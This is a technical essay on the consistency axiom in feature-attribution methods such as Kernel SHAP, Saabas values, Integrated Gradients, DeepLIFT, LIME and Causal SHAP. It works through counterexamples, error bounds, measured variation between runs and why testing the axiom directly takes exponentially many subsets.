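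The weights π(S) are called the Shapley kernel:

$$\pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}.$$

When every subset is included with these weights, the solution is exactly the Shapley values. The kernel gives the most weight to very small and very large subsets. With 15 features, a subset of one feature gets 1,716 times the weight of a subset of seven.

In model B, learning Fever raises v by 20, learning Cough raises it by 25, and learning both raises it by 65. The two single-feature subsets have equal weight, so the regression finds the attributions closest to 20 and 25 that add up to 65. Since 20 and 25 add up to 45, it splits the remaining 20 equally and gets 30 for Fever and 35 for Cough, which are the Shapley values.

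We can also write the solution without a regression. Let

$$b_i = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{S \ni i,\ S \ne N} \pi(S)\,[v(S) - v(\varnothing)],$$

and let $\bar b$ be the average of these numbers over all features. Then

$$\phi_i = \frac{v(N) - v(\varnothing)}{M} + M\,(b_i - \bar b).$$

Each feature starts with an equal share of the total. It then gains credit if the subsets that contain it have higher values than the subsets that contain other features, and loses credit if they have lower values. In model B, the equal share is 32.5, and Fever loses 2.5 while Cough gains 2.5.

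With many features we can't compute v for every subset, so Kernel SHAP samples subsets with probabilities proportional to the kernel and fits the regression to those. Each value of v helps to estimate all M attributions, whereas in permutation sampling it helps to estimate only those of the features added just before and just after it was computed. This reuse is the main reason Kernel SHAP tends to need fewer model runs for the same accuracy.

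Sampling the regression introduces some bias. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) removed it by estimating only the b_i from the sample and keeping the rest of the formula exact. *Adalina* (2026) gives a version of this estimator that starts with the equal shares and adds corrections that sum to zero, so local accuracy holds for any sample. But *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) reports that the unbiased version is less accurate than the original.

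### Why shared subsets don't make Kernel SHAP consistent

Suppose that a model has three features, v(∅) is 0, and Kernel SHAP samples only the subsets {1} and {2}. The regression can match both values perfectly by setting φ₁ = v(1) and φ₂ = v(2). Feature 3 gets whatever is left:

$$\phi_3 = v(123) - v(1) - v(2).$$

If we now add to the model a term that outputs 1 when feature 1 or feature 2 is present, none of feature 3's marginal contributions change, because the term doesn't involve feature 3. But v(1), v(2) and v(123) each rise by 1, so feature 3's attribution falls by 1. This violates the axiom even though both runs used the same subsets.

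The violation occurs because the regression credits the new term twice, once to feature 1 and once to feature 2, and must subtract the excess from feature 3. Sampling {1, 2} as well would have revealed the overlap.

The same thing can happen whenever a run uses v(S) to compute feature i's attribution but never computes v(S ∪ {i}). If a change to the model moves both values by the same amount and leaves v unchanged everywhere else, none of feature i's marginal contributions changes. The attribution still changes, because the run uses only one of the two values. If it rises, the reverse change makes it fall. With 20 features, a run that samples a few thousand of the million or so subsets will include many subsets S without the matching S ∪ {i}.

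A common improvement, paired sampling, adds the complement of every sampled subset. In the three-feature example, this adds {2, 3} and {1, 3}, and feature 3's attribution becomes the average of v(13) − v(1) and v(23) − v(2). Both are marginal contributions of feature 3, so the violation disappears.

With four features, a sampled estimate can violate consistency. Suppose a run samples {1}, {2}, {3} and their complements, and a model that always outputs 0 is changed to output 1 only when all four features are present. Feature 4's contribution when added last rises from 0 to 1, and its other contributions stay at 0. The regression gives 1/2 to each of the first three features, so feature 4's attribution falls from 0 to −1/2, although its Shapley value rises from 0 to 1/4.

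These examples use far fewer subsets than anyone would with so few features. In practice, Kernel SHAP would compute all 14 subset values for four features and be exact. The examples show what can go wrong in models with many features, where there are too many subsets to evaluate them all.

Sharing the subsets is still worthwhile. The regression is linear in v, so with shared subsets the difference between two models' attributions equals the attributions Kernel SHAP computes for the difference between the models. A small update therefore produces only a small error in the comparison, even if the error in each model's attributions is large. With separate samples, the comparison includes the full error of both runs.

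Regularisation can remove even the guarantee in the limit. Some users tell Kernel SHAP to keep only the ten most important features and set the rest to zero, to make the explanation easier to read. If a model update makes another feature important enough to enter the top ten, the feature it displaces drops to zero even though its contributions haven't changed. More samples won't fix this. The theorem that links Kernel SHAP to the Shapley values assumes no regularisation.

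### Error bounds

We cannot work out how large a sample we need from convergence alone. For permutation sampling, we can calculate a sufficient sample size directly from Hoeffding's inequality. Kernel SHAP is harder to analyse because its estimates come from solving a regression with randomly chosen rows.

*Shapley Values* (2025), a paper on paired sampling, shows that Kernel SHAP's errors approach a normal distribution as the number of samples grows, and gives a formula for the distribution's covariance. It checks the formula on a four-feature example, where the exact values are easy to compute. It also notes that if v has no interactions between features, Kernel SHAP is exact once it has sampled enough different subsets to determine the regression.

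The other kind of result holds for a given finite sample. Musco and Witter proved one for Leverage SHAP, their modified version of Kernel SHAP. It changes how often the method samples subsets of each size. Kernel SHAP with 15 features draws subsets of size one four times as often as subsets of size seven, whereas Leverage SHAP draws every size equally often. These probabilities come from leverage scores, which measure how much each row matters to a regression. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates satisfy

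$$\|\hat\phi - \phi\|^2 \le \varepsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2$$

after $O\bigl(M\log(M/\delta) + M/(\varepsilon\delta)\bigr)$ evaluations of v. The number γ measures how badly a linear model fits v, and is zero if there are no interactions. The budget grows only slightly faster than the number of features, although there are 2^M subsets.

The bound applies to the list of attributions as a whole, so an error small compared with the largest attributions can still exceed a minor feature's entire attribution. As with rounding errors, if the error is at most r for each of two models, a consistency violation can be no larger than 2r. If each bound fails with probability at most δ, this holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

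Musco and Witter tested the methods on eight datasets, using boosted trees so that Tree SHAP could supply the true values. With ten evaluations per feature, the mean squared error on the Communities dataset was 11.8% of the squared size of the attributions for basic Kernel SHAP, 2.3% for the optimised version in the SHAP package and 1.4% for Leverage SHAP. Even Leverage SHAP's 1.4% corresponds to a typical error of about 12% of the attributions' overall size, which is enough to reorder features with similar scores. Their released code differs slightly from the algorithm in the proof, because it fixes the number of evaluations exactly. They expect the guarantee to carry over but haven't proved it.

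Chen and colleagues then proved finite-sample bounds for Kernel SHAP itself in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (2025). In *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2026), Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier still write that they know of no guarantee for estimators based on weighted least squares. Their method adds terms to the regression for interactions between two or three features. It converged faster than Kernel SHAP on four of six datasets but was slower on the other two until the budget grew.

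Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, combine the two approaches. They first fit a simpler model, such as boosted trees, to the sampled values of v and compute that model's Shapley values exactly. They then use sampling to estimate the Shapley values of the difference between v and this model, and add the two results. A better fit leaves less to estimate. To keep the result unbiased, they never correct a fitted model using the subsets it was trained on. They split the sample into ten parts, train on nine, correct on the tenth, and average over the ten ways of doing this.

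They compared their tree-based version, Tree MSR, with older methods on eight datasets, using 40 evaluations per feature. The table converts their mean squared errors into typical errors, as a percentage of the attributions' overall size. The last column follows from the arguments above.

| Method | Typical error | Always consistent with shared draws? |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation SHAP | 3.8% | yes |
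| Kernel SHAP | 3.0% | no |
| Leverage SHAP | 2.1% | no |
| Tree MSR | 1.2% | no |

Tree MSR had the lowest mean error on seven of the eight datasets. Some of its advantage may come from the choice of models. The models for the larger datasets were random forests, which boosted trees should be good at imitating, while those for the smaller datasets were neural networks. Tree MSR was less accurate than Kernel SHAP with very small budgets.

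The more accurate methods all get more out of each evaluation by using values of v individually rather than in pairs that differ by one feature. This is also why they can violate the axiom when they share subsets. Accuracy matters more when explaining a single model, so Tree MSR or Leverage SHAP is the better choice there. To check whether an update reduced a feature's contributions, I would accept permutation sampling's larger error in exchange for a comparison whose direction can't be wrong.

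### Measured variation between runs

The consistency axiom applies to two runs of a method on the same model. If the value function is fixed, any difference between the runs violates the axiom, because one run gives some feature a lower attribution even though its contributions have not changed.

Lundberg and Lee measured this variation in 2017 on two decision trees, one using all ten of its features and the other using only three of 100. They estimated one feature's attribution 200 times at each sample size and plotted the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Kernel SHAP needed fewer evaluations than permutation sampling to narrow this range. LIME could converge to a value significantly different from the Shapley value, an error that more samples would not have corrected.

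In 2019, Lundberg and colleagues estimated how much processor time sampling would need to make the variation negligible. They used a kidney-disease model with 333 features and required each attribution's standard deviation between runs to be below 1% of the tenth-largest feature's impact. Sampling would have taken almost two days for ordinary attributions and over three years for interaction values, which assign credit to pairs of features. The years of processor time mentioned in their introduction refer to the interaction values. These estimates predate Leverage SHAP and Tree MSR, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

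Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed recent study, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They trained five types of model on each of four datasets, which had 8 to 16 features and covered income, diabetes and two kinds of credit risk. They then explained every test prediction five times with the model held fixed, drawing a new background set of 100 rows each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs.

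The results for one model type, a transformer for tabular data, show how much the explanations varied:

| Dataset | Test cases | Top feature differed among the five runs | Top three differed between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 8% of cases | 28% of pairs |
| Diabetes | 79 | 11% of cases | 30% of pairs |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 68% of cases | 49% of pairs |

The numerical changes were usually small. But when several features have similar attributions, a small change can reorder them, and many people read only the top of the list.

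For one German Credit applicant, whom the model rated a bad risk with probability 0.94, no two of the five runs gave the same top three features. No feature was in the top three in more than three runs. The feature "number of existing credits" ranked anywhere from second to eleventh, with attributions from 0.004 to 0.084. If a lender had to give this applicant reasons for a refusal, the reasons would depend on which run it used.

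On most of these datasets, the variation came from changing the background set rather than from subset sampling. They have at most ten features, so Kernel SHAP's budget covered every subset and the attributions were exact for each background set. Every run used a different value function, so these differences don't violate the axiom. With the full training set as background, the variation on Diabetes disappeared. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 rows reduced the share of pairs with a different top three from 49% to 19%.

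German Credit, by contrast, has 16 features, so the budget of 1,024 covered less than 2% of the subsets. Even with the full training set as background, the top three features differed in roughly 9–13% of pairs for the two types of neural network, under three of the four ways of choosing background rows. The background was no longer changing, so subset sampling is the likely cause of these differences, which violate the axiom.

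The problem gets worse with more features. On a heart-arrhythmia dataset with 278 features, where each explanation was limited to ten, the top feature differed among the five runs for more than half of the patients. The top three differed in about 80% of pairs. This experiment changed both the background and the subsets, so it can't separate their effects.

Low variation between runs doesn't prove accuracy either. Hwang and colleagues also summarised the background data with k-means clustering, which made the runs agree much more closely. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-background result in 89% of comparisons, against 6% when the background was a random selection of rows. The clustered background defines a different value function, so the runs agreed on attributions for that function rather than for the full-background one.

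Repeating runs to measure the variation is slow. One set of 9,000 explanations took about 24 hours on a data-centre GPU, so five runs would take about five days. Covert and Lee's method is faster because it estimates the standard error of each attribution during a single run. It stops sampling when the largest standard error is small compared with the spread of the attributions. This stopping rule may give two models different numbers of subsets, so anyone comparing them should turn it off and fix the number of samples.

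Setting the same random seed for both versions of the model may not give them the same draws. Hwang and colleagues report that the seed had no effect on which subsets Kernel SHAP sampled in their setup. It is safer to generate the orders and background rows once, save them, and reuse them for both versions.

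## Counterexamples: methods with no guarantee

A method has no consistency guarantee if, for even one pair of models, a feature's attribution falls from the first model to the second although none of its marginal contributions does.

The easiest counterexamples use two models with the same value function. A consistent method must give both models the same attributions, so any difference violates consistency.

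### Saabas values, gain and split count

Ando Saabas described the first of these methods in a blog post about random forests. It follows the input's path through a tree from the root to a leaf. Each node has an average output over the training samples that reached it, and at each split on the path, the method credits the change in this average to the feature tested. For an ensemble, it sums the credits across trees. The changes along a path sum to the prediction minus the overall average, so local accuracy holds. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) reported that XGBoost then used this method to explain individual predictions.

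That paper contains the first version of the fever-and-cough example. Model A's tree tests Fever first, and model B's tests Cough first. For a patient with both symptoms, the node averages in model A are 20, 40 and 80, so Fever gets 20 and Cough 40. In model B they are 25, 50 and 90, so Cough gets 25 and Fever 40. From model A to model B, Cough's credit falls from 40 to 25 although both of its marginal contributions increase, and Fever's credit doubles although its contributions stay the same.

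The change in split order is realistic because tree-building algorithms usually choose the split that most reduces the squared error. In model A the two symptoms tie, but in model B splitting first on Cough reduces the mean squared error by 625, compared with 400 for Fever. The extra 10 points that make Cough more important also move it to the root, where it gets less credit.

Gain and split count, two common measures of a feature's importance across a whole dataset, fail on the same pair of trees. Gain is the total error reduction from all the splits on a feature, and split count is the number of those splits. The table assumes that the four types of patient are equally common and that the labels match the model's outputs exactly.

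| Score | Cough in A | Cough in B | Fever in A | Fever in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saabas value | 40 | 25 | 20 | 40 |
| Gain | 800 | 625 | 400 | 800 |
| Split count | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 30 | 35 | 30 | 30 |
| Mean size of Shapley values | 20 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Permutation importance | 1,600 | 2,050 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

The Saabas and Shapley values in the table explain one prediction, while the other four scores describe the whole dataset. The consistency axiom is about single predictions, so it applies to the dataset-wide scores only by analogy. Making the analogy precise requires a value function for the dataset, and a natural choice is the variance in the model's output that the known features explain. In model A, this is 400 for either symptom alone and 1,200 for both. In model B, it is 400 for Fever, 625 for Cough and 1,425 for both. Cough's contribution therefore rises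 from 400 to 625 when no other feature is known and from 800 to 1,025 when Fever is already known, while its gain and split count both fall.

Lundberg and colleagues concluded in 2018 that, of the methods they compared, only SHAP values and permutation importance are consistent. Permutation importance is the increase in a model's error after shuffling one feature's column. If the features are independent and the model fits its labels perfectly, the expected increase in squared error is exactly twice the explained variance lost by leaving that feature out. That loss is the feature's leave-one-out score under the dataset's value function, so permutation importance satisfies the analogous axiom in this case.

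The mean absolute Shapley value isn't consistent, even though it ranks the symptoms correctly here. Suppose a model with one feature outputs 1 for half the inputs and −1 for the rest. A second model outputs 2 for an eighth of them, −2 for another eighth and 0 otherwise. The feature explains a variance of 1 in both models, but its mean absolute Shapley value is 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The Shapley value's guarantee for single predictions therefore doesn't automatically extend to averages of absolute values.

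### Is the single order to blame?

Lundberg and colleagues (2019) point out that Saabas values are computed like SHAP values, but with only one feature order, the order in which the tree's decision path tests the features. They attribute the method's inconsistency to not averaging over all orders.

We can test this diagnosis by keeping the order fixed for both models.

| Order | Cough in A | Cough in B | Fever in A | Fever in B |
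|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, then Cough | 40 | 45 | 20 | 20 |
| Cough, then Fever | 20 | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| Each tree's own order (Saabas) | 40 | 25 | 20 | 40 |

With either fixed order, Cough's credit rises by 5 and Fever's stays the same, as the axiom requires. The Saabas method violates the axiom because it uses a different order for each model, so it measures Cough's contribution in second place for one model and in first place for the other. Averaging over all orders fixes this, but so does using the same order for every model. Of these two fixes, only averaging also provides symmetry, which Saabas values lack.

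The 2019 paper also argues that Saabas values must violate consistency because they are locally accurate but don't match the SHAP values. The argument doesn't account for the missing symmetry axiom, but the pair of trees proves the conclusion directly.

Model A alone is enough for a counterexample. If we redraw its tree with Cough at the root, the tree computes the same function, but Cough's Saabas value drops from 40 to 20.

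The effect grows with depth. Suppose a model outputs 1 only when ten independent yes/no features are all present, and each is present half the time. For an input with all ten, the first feature on the path gets about 0.001 and the last gets 0.5, whereas each SHAP value is about 0.1. Lundberg and colleagues describe this as a bias against splits near the root, but the direction of the bias depends on the function. If a model outputs 1 when either of two symptoms is present, then for a patient with both, the first test determines the output. The symptom tested first gets the entire credit of 0.25, and the other gets nothing.

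### The infinite-ensemble theorem

Lundberg and colleagues also prove that Saabas values equal SHAP values for an infinite ensemble of totally random, fully developed trees on binary features. "Totally random" means that the choice of feature at each split ignores the labels, and "fully developed" means that each path tests every feature.

In such a tree, an input's path tests all the features in a random order, so the Saabas values are the marginal contributions for that order. An infinite ensemble contains every order equally often, so averaging over its trees gives the Shapley formula. In model B, for example, Cough gets 25 from trees that test it first and 45 from trees that test it second, and the average, 35, is its SHAP value.

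The features have to be binary because a path never needs to test a yes/no feature twice, but it can test a numeric feature, such as age, both above and below Cough. Some of the information about age then comes before Cough and some after, so the path doesn't correspond to any single order of the features.

The SHAP values in this theorem use the conditional value function. In a fully developed tree, the samples at a node are exactly those that match the input on every feature tested so far, so the node's average is a conditional expectation. Path-dependent Tree SHAP can give different values for the same forest. In the Tree SHAP example, fever and cough are correlated among the ten patients. If the model outputs 80 for a fever and ignores coughs, a patient with both symptoms gets a Saabas value of 12 for Cough in the infinite forest. This matches the conditional Shapley value, while path-dependent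 Tree SHAP gives 6.

The result resembles the infinite-sample guarantee for permutation sampling, but permutation sampling gives a better estimate by drawing more orders for the same model, whereas the number of trees is part of the model. In the idealised forest, all the trees compute the same function, so an extra tree only adds another order. In a boosted model, each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, so an extra tree changes the function being explained.

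Adding more trees doesn't necessarily vary the order in which features are tested either. If we built a thousand trees for model B by always choosing the best split, every one would test Cough first, so averaging them would leave Cough's Saabas value at 25.

Real ensembles are also far from fully developed. The mortality model in the 2019 paper has 6,765 trees, but none is deeper than four levels, so a path tests at most four of the 79 features. Even if all the features were binary, a fully developed tree would need 2^79 leaves. The paper notes that practical ensembles are not infinite, random or fully developed, and recommends computing SHAP values exactly. I agree, and would put Saabas values in the "no guarantee" category for any model trained in practice.

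The same paper cites a similar result for gain, which recovers the mutual information between each feature and the outcome in an infinite ensemble of this kind. It adds that gain is biased in finite ensembles built by choosing the best splits.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients credits feature i with the slopes of the model along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

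With the single baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), the models x₁x₂ and x₁x₂³ have the same value function, which is 1 when both features are known and 0 otherwise. A consistent method must therefore give both models the same attributions.

On the line, both features equal α. The slope in x₁ is α for the first model and α³ for the second. Feature 1's credit therefore falls from

$$\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = \frac12 \quad\text{to}\quad \int_0^1 \alpha^3\,d\alpha = \frac14,$$

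while feature 2's rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Baseline Shapley gives each feature 1/2 in both models.

The two methods disagree because Integrated Gradients depends on how the model behaves between the baseline and the input. It satisfies a version of consistency that takes this behaviour into account. Suppose that at every point on the line

$$(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f'}{\partial x_i} \;\ge\; (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

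Integrating both sides shows that feature i's credit in f′ is at least its credit in f. Sundararajan and Najmi state a closely related axiom for models whose output never falls as the feature rises, and trace it to Young's 1985 paper. By this standard, Integrated Gradients correctly gives feature 1 less credit in the second model, because x₂³ is smaller than x₂ when x₂ is between 0 and 1.

The derivative version is the weaker requirement if its premise has to hold throughout the box between the baseline and the input. Each marginal contribution is the total change in the model's output along one edge of this box, so a change to the model that lowers no slope in the box can't lower a contribution. A consistent method therefore satisfies the derivative version, but the converse is false, because Integrated Gradients satisfies the derivative version without being consistent.

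If a feature is above its baseline value and its Integrated Gradients credit falls between two versions of a model, an auditor can still conclude that the model's slope with respect to that feature fell somewhere on the line from the baseline to the input. This is useful for a feature like blood pressure, whose intermediate values are meaningful, but less so for Fever and Cough, which are either present or absent.

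GradientSHAP, which averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from the data, is not consistent even with unlimited samples. If the background data consists only of (0, 0), it converges to Integrated Gradients, so feature 1's credit still falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The table of methods and axioms in Sarpong and Commey's survey mistakenly lists GradientSHAP as consistent given enough samples.

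The same table correctly marks Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LIME as inconsistent in general, but the survey gives no counterexamples. The table also marks occlusion as inconsistent, which is wrong for the common version that replaces one feature with a fixed baseline value, because that version is leave-one-out, which satisfies the axiom.

### DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP

DeepLIFT explains a neural network by comparing each neuron's activity on the input with its activity on a reference input. It divides the change in each neuron's output by the change in that neuron's input to get a multiplier. It then works backwards through the network, combining these multipliers by multiplication to find each feature's share of the change in the prediction.

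Lundberg and Lee inferred that DeepLIFT is inconsistent from the fact that it satisfies local accuracy but doesn't produce Shapley values. Such a method might lack symmetry instead, so we need an actual counterexample. A single neuron is enough. Let ReLU(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and compare

$$f = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad f' = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 - 2)$$

at the input (1, 1) with reference (0, 0). Both output 1 if both features are known and 0 otherwise, so their value functions are identical.

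In f, the quantity inside the ReLU rises from −1 to 1 and the output rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1/2 and each feature gets 1/2. In f′, the quantity inside rises from −2 to 1, so the multiplier is 1/3. Feature 1, which has a weight of 2, gets 2/3 and feature 2 gets 1/3. Feature 2's credit falls from 1/2 to 1/3 although its marginal contributions are unchanged, so DeepLIFT violates consistency. Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions as DeepLIFT for both neurons.

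DeepLIFT has two rules for computing multipliers, Rescale and RevealCancel. RevealCancel treats positive and negative changes separately, but here both features push the neuron in the same direction, so the two rules agree and both violate consistency.

Lundberg and Lee's proposed improvement, Deep SHAP, computes SHAP values for each component of a network and combines them with DeepLIFT's chain of multipliers. A ReLU has only one input, which receives all the credit, so in this example Deep SHAP has the same multipliers and attributions as DeepLIFT. Sarpong and Commey state that Deep SHAP is exact for networks of linear and ReLU layers with a single baseline. The second neuron is a counterexample, because its Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2 and Deep SHAP's attributions differ from them.

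Deep SHAP can also give different attributions for the same function, depending on how the network computes it. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with the product x₁x₂x₃, where all three features change from 0 to 1. The features get 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, but 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first.

They offer the product as an analogy, but the problem also arises with max pooling, one of the components for which Lundberg and Lee designed Deep SHAP. A network can calculate the maximum of three features as max(max(x₁, x₂), x₃) or as max(x₁, max(x₂, x₃)). When all three features change from 0 to 1, Deep SHAP splits the credit for each maximum equally between its two inputs, so it produces the same two lists of attributions as in the product example. Calculating each component's SHAP values exactly doesn't prevent the error, which comes from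 chaining them together.

### LIME

Like Kernel SHAP, LIME fits a linear model to a model's outputs on masked versions of the input, but it gives more weight to versions that are closer to the original. Lundberg and Lee wrote that with LIME's weights "local accuracy and/or consistency are violated", without determining which. Which of these properties fail depends on how LIME measures distance.

Suppose that LIME uses all the masks and no regularisation, and that its weights decrease exponentially with the squared Euclidean distance from the full mask. That squared distance is the number of missing features, so each missing feature multiplies the weight by the same factor. Under these weights, the presence of one feature is independent of the presence of the others. The coefficient of feature i is then the weighted average output with i present minus the weighted average output with i absent:

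$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} q_S\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where q_S is the share of the weight that falls on S among masks of the other features. These shares are positive and don't depend on the model, so this version of LIME is consistent and only local accuracy fails.

Consistency can also fail with cosine distance, which Sarpong and Commey give as the original choice. For a mask that keeps s of three features, the cosine distance from the full mask is $d = 1 - \sqrt{s/3}$. If the weight is $\exp(-d^2/\sigma^2)$ with σ = 0.25, masks that keep three, two, one and no features have weights of about 1, 0.58, 0.06 and 0.0000001.

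One model always outputs 0, and a second outputs 1 when features 1 and 2 are both present and 0 otherwise. Feature 3 has no effect in either model. For the second model, fitting the regression to all eight masks gives features 1 and 2 an attribution of 0.89 each and feature 3 an attribution of −0.02. Feature 3's attribution is 0 in the first model, so it falls even though the feature's contributions are the same in both.

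This violation is small, but sampling more masks won't remove it. The failure of local accuracy is larger. The attributions sum to 1.76, but the new model's output rises by only 1 from the empty mask to the full one. Adding LIME's fitted base value of −0.80 brings the total to 0.96 instead of the correct 1.

We couldn't have found this violation with only two features. With two features, and any positive weights that depend only on the number of features present, each coefficient is a weighted average of that feature's two marginal contributions. LIME therefore handles models A and B correctly, which shows that passing one test pair doesn't establish a guarantee.

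Limiting LIME to a few features, as people often do in practice, can cause larger violations, just as it does for Kernel SHAP.

### Causal SHAP

A published proof of consistency can also cover a different quantity from the one the method reports. Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, set out to reduce the credit that SHAP gives to features that are merely correlated with the outcome. Their method has four main steps:

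1. Infer a causal graph from the data.
2. Estimate each feature's total causal effect W_i on the outcome, and convert it into a share $\gamma_i = |W_i| / \sum_j |W_j|$.
3. Compute Shapley values with a value function based on the causal graph, and multiply each by γ_i to get φ_i^c.
4. Rescale the results so that they add up to the prediction minus the average output:

$$\phi_i^n = \phi_i^c \times \frac{f(x) - E[f(X)]}{\sum_j \phi_j^c}.$$

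Ng and colleagues prove consistency for the values from step 3. Their proof is correct as long as the causal graph and the shares stay the same, because each value is then a sum of marginal contributions with fixed non-negative weights. The method's final output is the rescaled values, and for these they say only that it is "easy to see" that the result still holds.

The consistency guarantee doesn't hold, even for the additive model f = ax₁ + bx₂. Suppose the features are independent with mean zero, neither causes the other, and the input is (1, 1). Then their Shapley values are a and b. Let the causal shares be 3/4 for feature 1 and 1/4 for feature 2. These shares come from the outcome in the data, so we can hold them fixed while changing the model.

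| a | b | After step 3 | f(x) − E[f(X)] | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.75, 0.75 | 4 | 2, 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75, 0.25 | 2 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.825, 0.25 | 2.1 | 1.61, 0.49 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.75, −0.5 | −1 | −3, 2 |

Between the first two rows, only feature 2's coefficient changes, but feature 1's final attribution falls from 2 to 1.5. Between the first and third rows, feature 1's coefficient rises from 1 to 1.1, yet its attribution falls from 2 to 1.61. The rescaling factor depends on both features, so changing one feature's coefficient also changes the other's attribution.

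The last row has a more serious problem, because both attributions have the wrong sign. Feature 1 raises the output by 1 but gets an attribution of −3, while feature 2 lowers it by 2 but gets 2. The values from step 3 have a positive sum and the output is below average, so rescaling reverses every sign. At b = −3 the step 3 values sum to zero and the formula is undefined.

Someone comparing two versions of a model could use the values from step 3 if both versions have the same causal graph and shares. These values satisfy consistency but not local accuracy. They can also hide a change completely, because a feature with no estimated causal effect on the outcome gets a value of zero in every model.

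In Ng and colleagues' lung-cancer simulation, smoking and stress affect both cancer risk and coffee drinking, but coffee has no effect on risk. Causal SHAP gives coffee a value of zero, which Ng and colleagues count as correct, while Kernel SHAP gives it 1.95. With a marginal value function, a feature that the model ignores gets a value of zero, so the Kernel SHAP result suggests that the trained model uses coffee to predict risk. If an update made the model rely on coffee twice as much, coffee's Causal SHAP value would still be zero.

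## Why a direct test needs exponentially many subsets, and what cheaper tests can show

The counterexamples above use models small enough to check by hand. For larger models, Lundberg and colleagues chose not to test consistency in 2019, because a test would mean "enumerating a search space exponential in the number of input features". That search space consists of the subsets in the axiom's premise.

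We can quickly check the axiom's conclusion by computing a feature's attribution in both models and seeing whether it fell. But a fall violates the axiom only if none of the feature's marginal contributions fell, and checking that with M features means comparing 2^(M−1) marginal contributions between the models.

| Features | Subsets to check for one feature | Time at a billion subsets per second |
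|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | – |
| 10 | 512 | under a microsecond |
| 30 | 536,870,912 | half a second |
| 79 (mortality data) | 3 × 10²³ | 10 million years |
| 333 (kidney data) | 9 × 10⁹⁹ | 3 × 10⁸³ years |

The last two rows are datasets from the 2019 paper, and the kidney data was the main dataset in its benchmark. A billion subsets per second is optimistic, because each check compares four values of v, and each value takes 200 model runs with the paper's 200 background samples.

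The search can stop at the first subset where the contribution fell, because the premise then fails. If the premise holds, the search has to go through every subset, so the test takes longest when the method is at fault.

It helps to rewrite the premise in terms of the difference between the two value functions, d(S) = v′(S) − v(S). The premise for feature i then becomes

$$d(S \cup \{i\}) \ge d(S) \quad \text{for all } S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}.$$

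In other words, d must be monotone in feature i, meaning that adding i to the known features never lowers d. Several results on monotonicity from computer science apply here.

### One unchecked subset can hide the exception

Suppose we can run both models but can't look inside them, and we have checked every subset except one, S. The value v′(S ∪ {i}) appears in only one of feature i's inequalities, the one for S. Another model could have a much lower value there and agree with f′ everywhere we have looked. The premise would hold for one of these models and fail for the other, and nothing we have computed tells us which one we have. (If S contains all the other features, v′(S ∪ {i}) is the prediction itself, which we know. The other model then has a higher v′(S) instead.)

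We might not be able to detect the exception from the attributions either. With a single baseline, v′ depends on the model's outputs at the points that take each feature from either the input or the baseline. These points are the corners of a box. Integrated Gradients depends only on the model's behaviour near the line between two opposite corners. If we change the model only near another corner, the original and changed models have the same Integrated Gradients attributions. The same drop in attribution can therefore violate consistency for one model but not the other.

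Choosing the subsets at random doesn't avoid this problem. If the exception is equally likely to be anywhere, checking q different subsets finds it with probability q/2^(M−1). With 30 features, a million checks would have about a 1 in 537 chance of finding it.

Even a complete enumeration of subsets shows only whether a method violated the axiom for one feature, one input, one pair of models and one value function. As we saw, LIME can handle models A and B correctly and still fail with three features. Testing every pair of models is unrealistic even if all outputs are 0 or 1. With a single baseline and three features, there are 256 possible value functions and 65,536 ordered pairs. With five features, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs, and if outputs can be any real number, there are infinitely many.

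### Looking inside the model

The argument above assumes the model is a black box. If we have its weights or trees, we can sometimes prove the premise without checking the subsets one by one.

Deciding whether a ReLU network is monotone in one input is still hard in the worst case. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a short proof that the problem is co-NP-complete, a result already known from work on extracting rules from networks. A counterexample is therefore quick to verify once found, but no algorithm can settle every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

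The proof starts from a logical formula with yes/no variables z. Wurm builds a network g(z) that outputs 1 when z satisfies the formula, and outputs 0 everywhere if no assignment satisfies it. The final network has an extra input t and outputs ReLU(g(z) − t). Raising t from 0 to 1 lowers the output wherever g is positive. The network is therefore monotone in t only if the formula has no solution, and deciding whether a formula has a solution is a standard hard problem.

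The same network shows that the consistency premise is hard to check. We can compare it with a model that always outputs 0, using an input of all ones and a baseline of all zeros. Each subset of the features other than t corresponds to one assignment of the formula's variables. The marginal contribution of t in the network is −1 for assignments that satisfy the formula and 0 for the rest, so the premise holds exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula.

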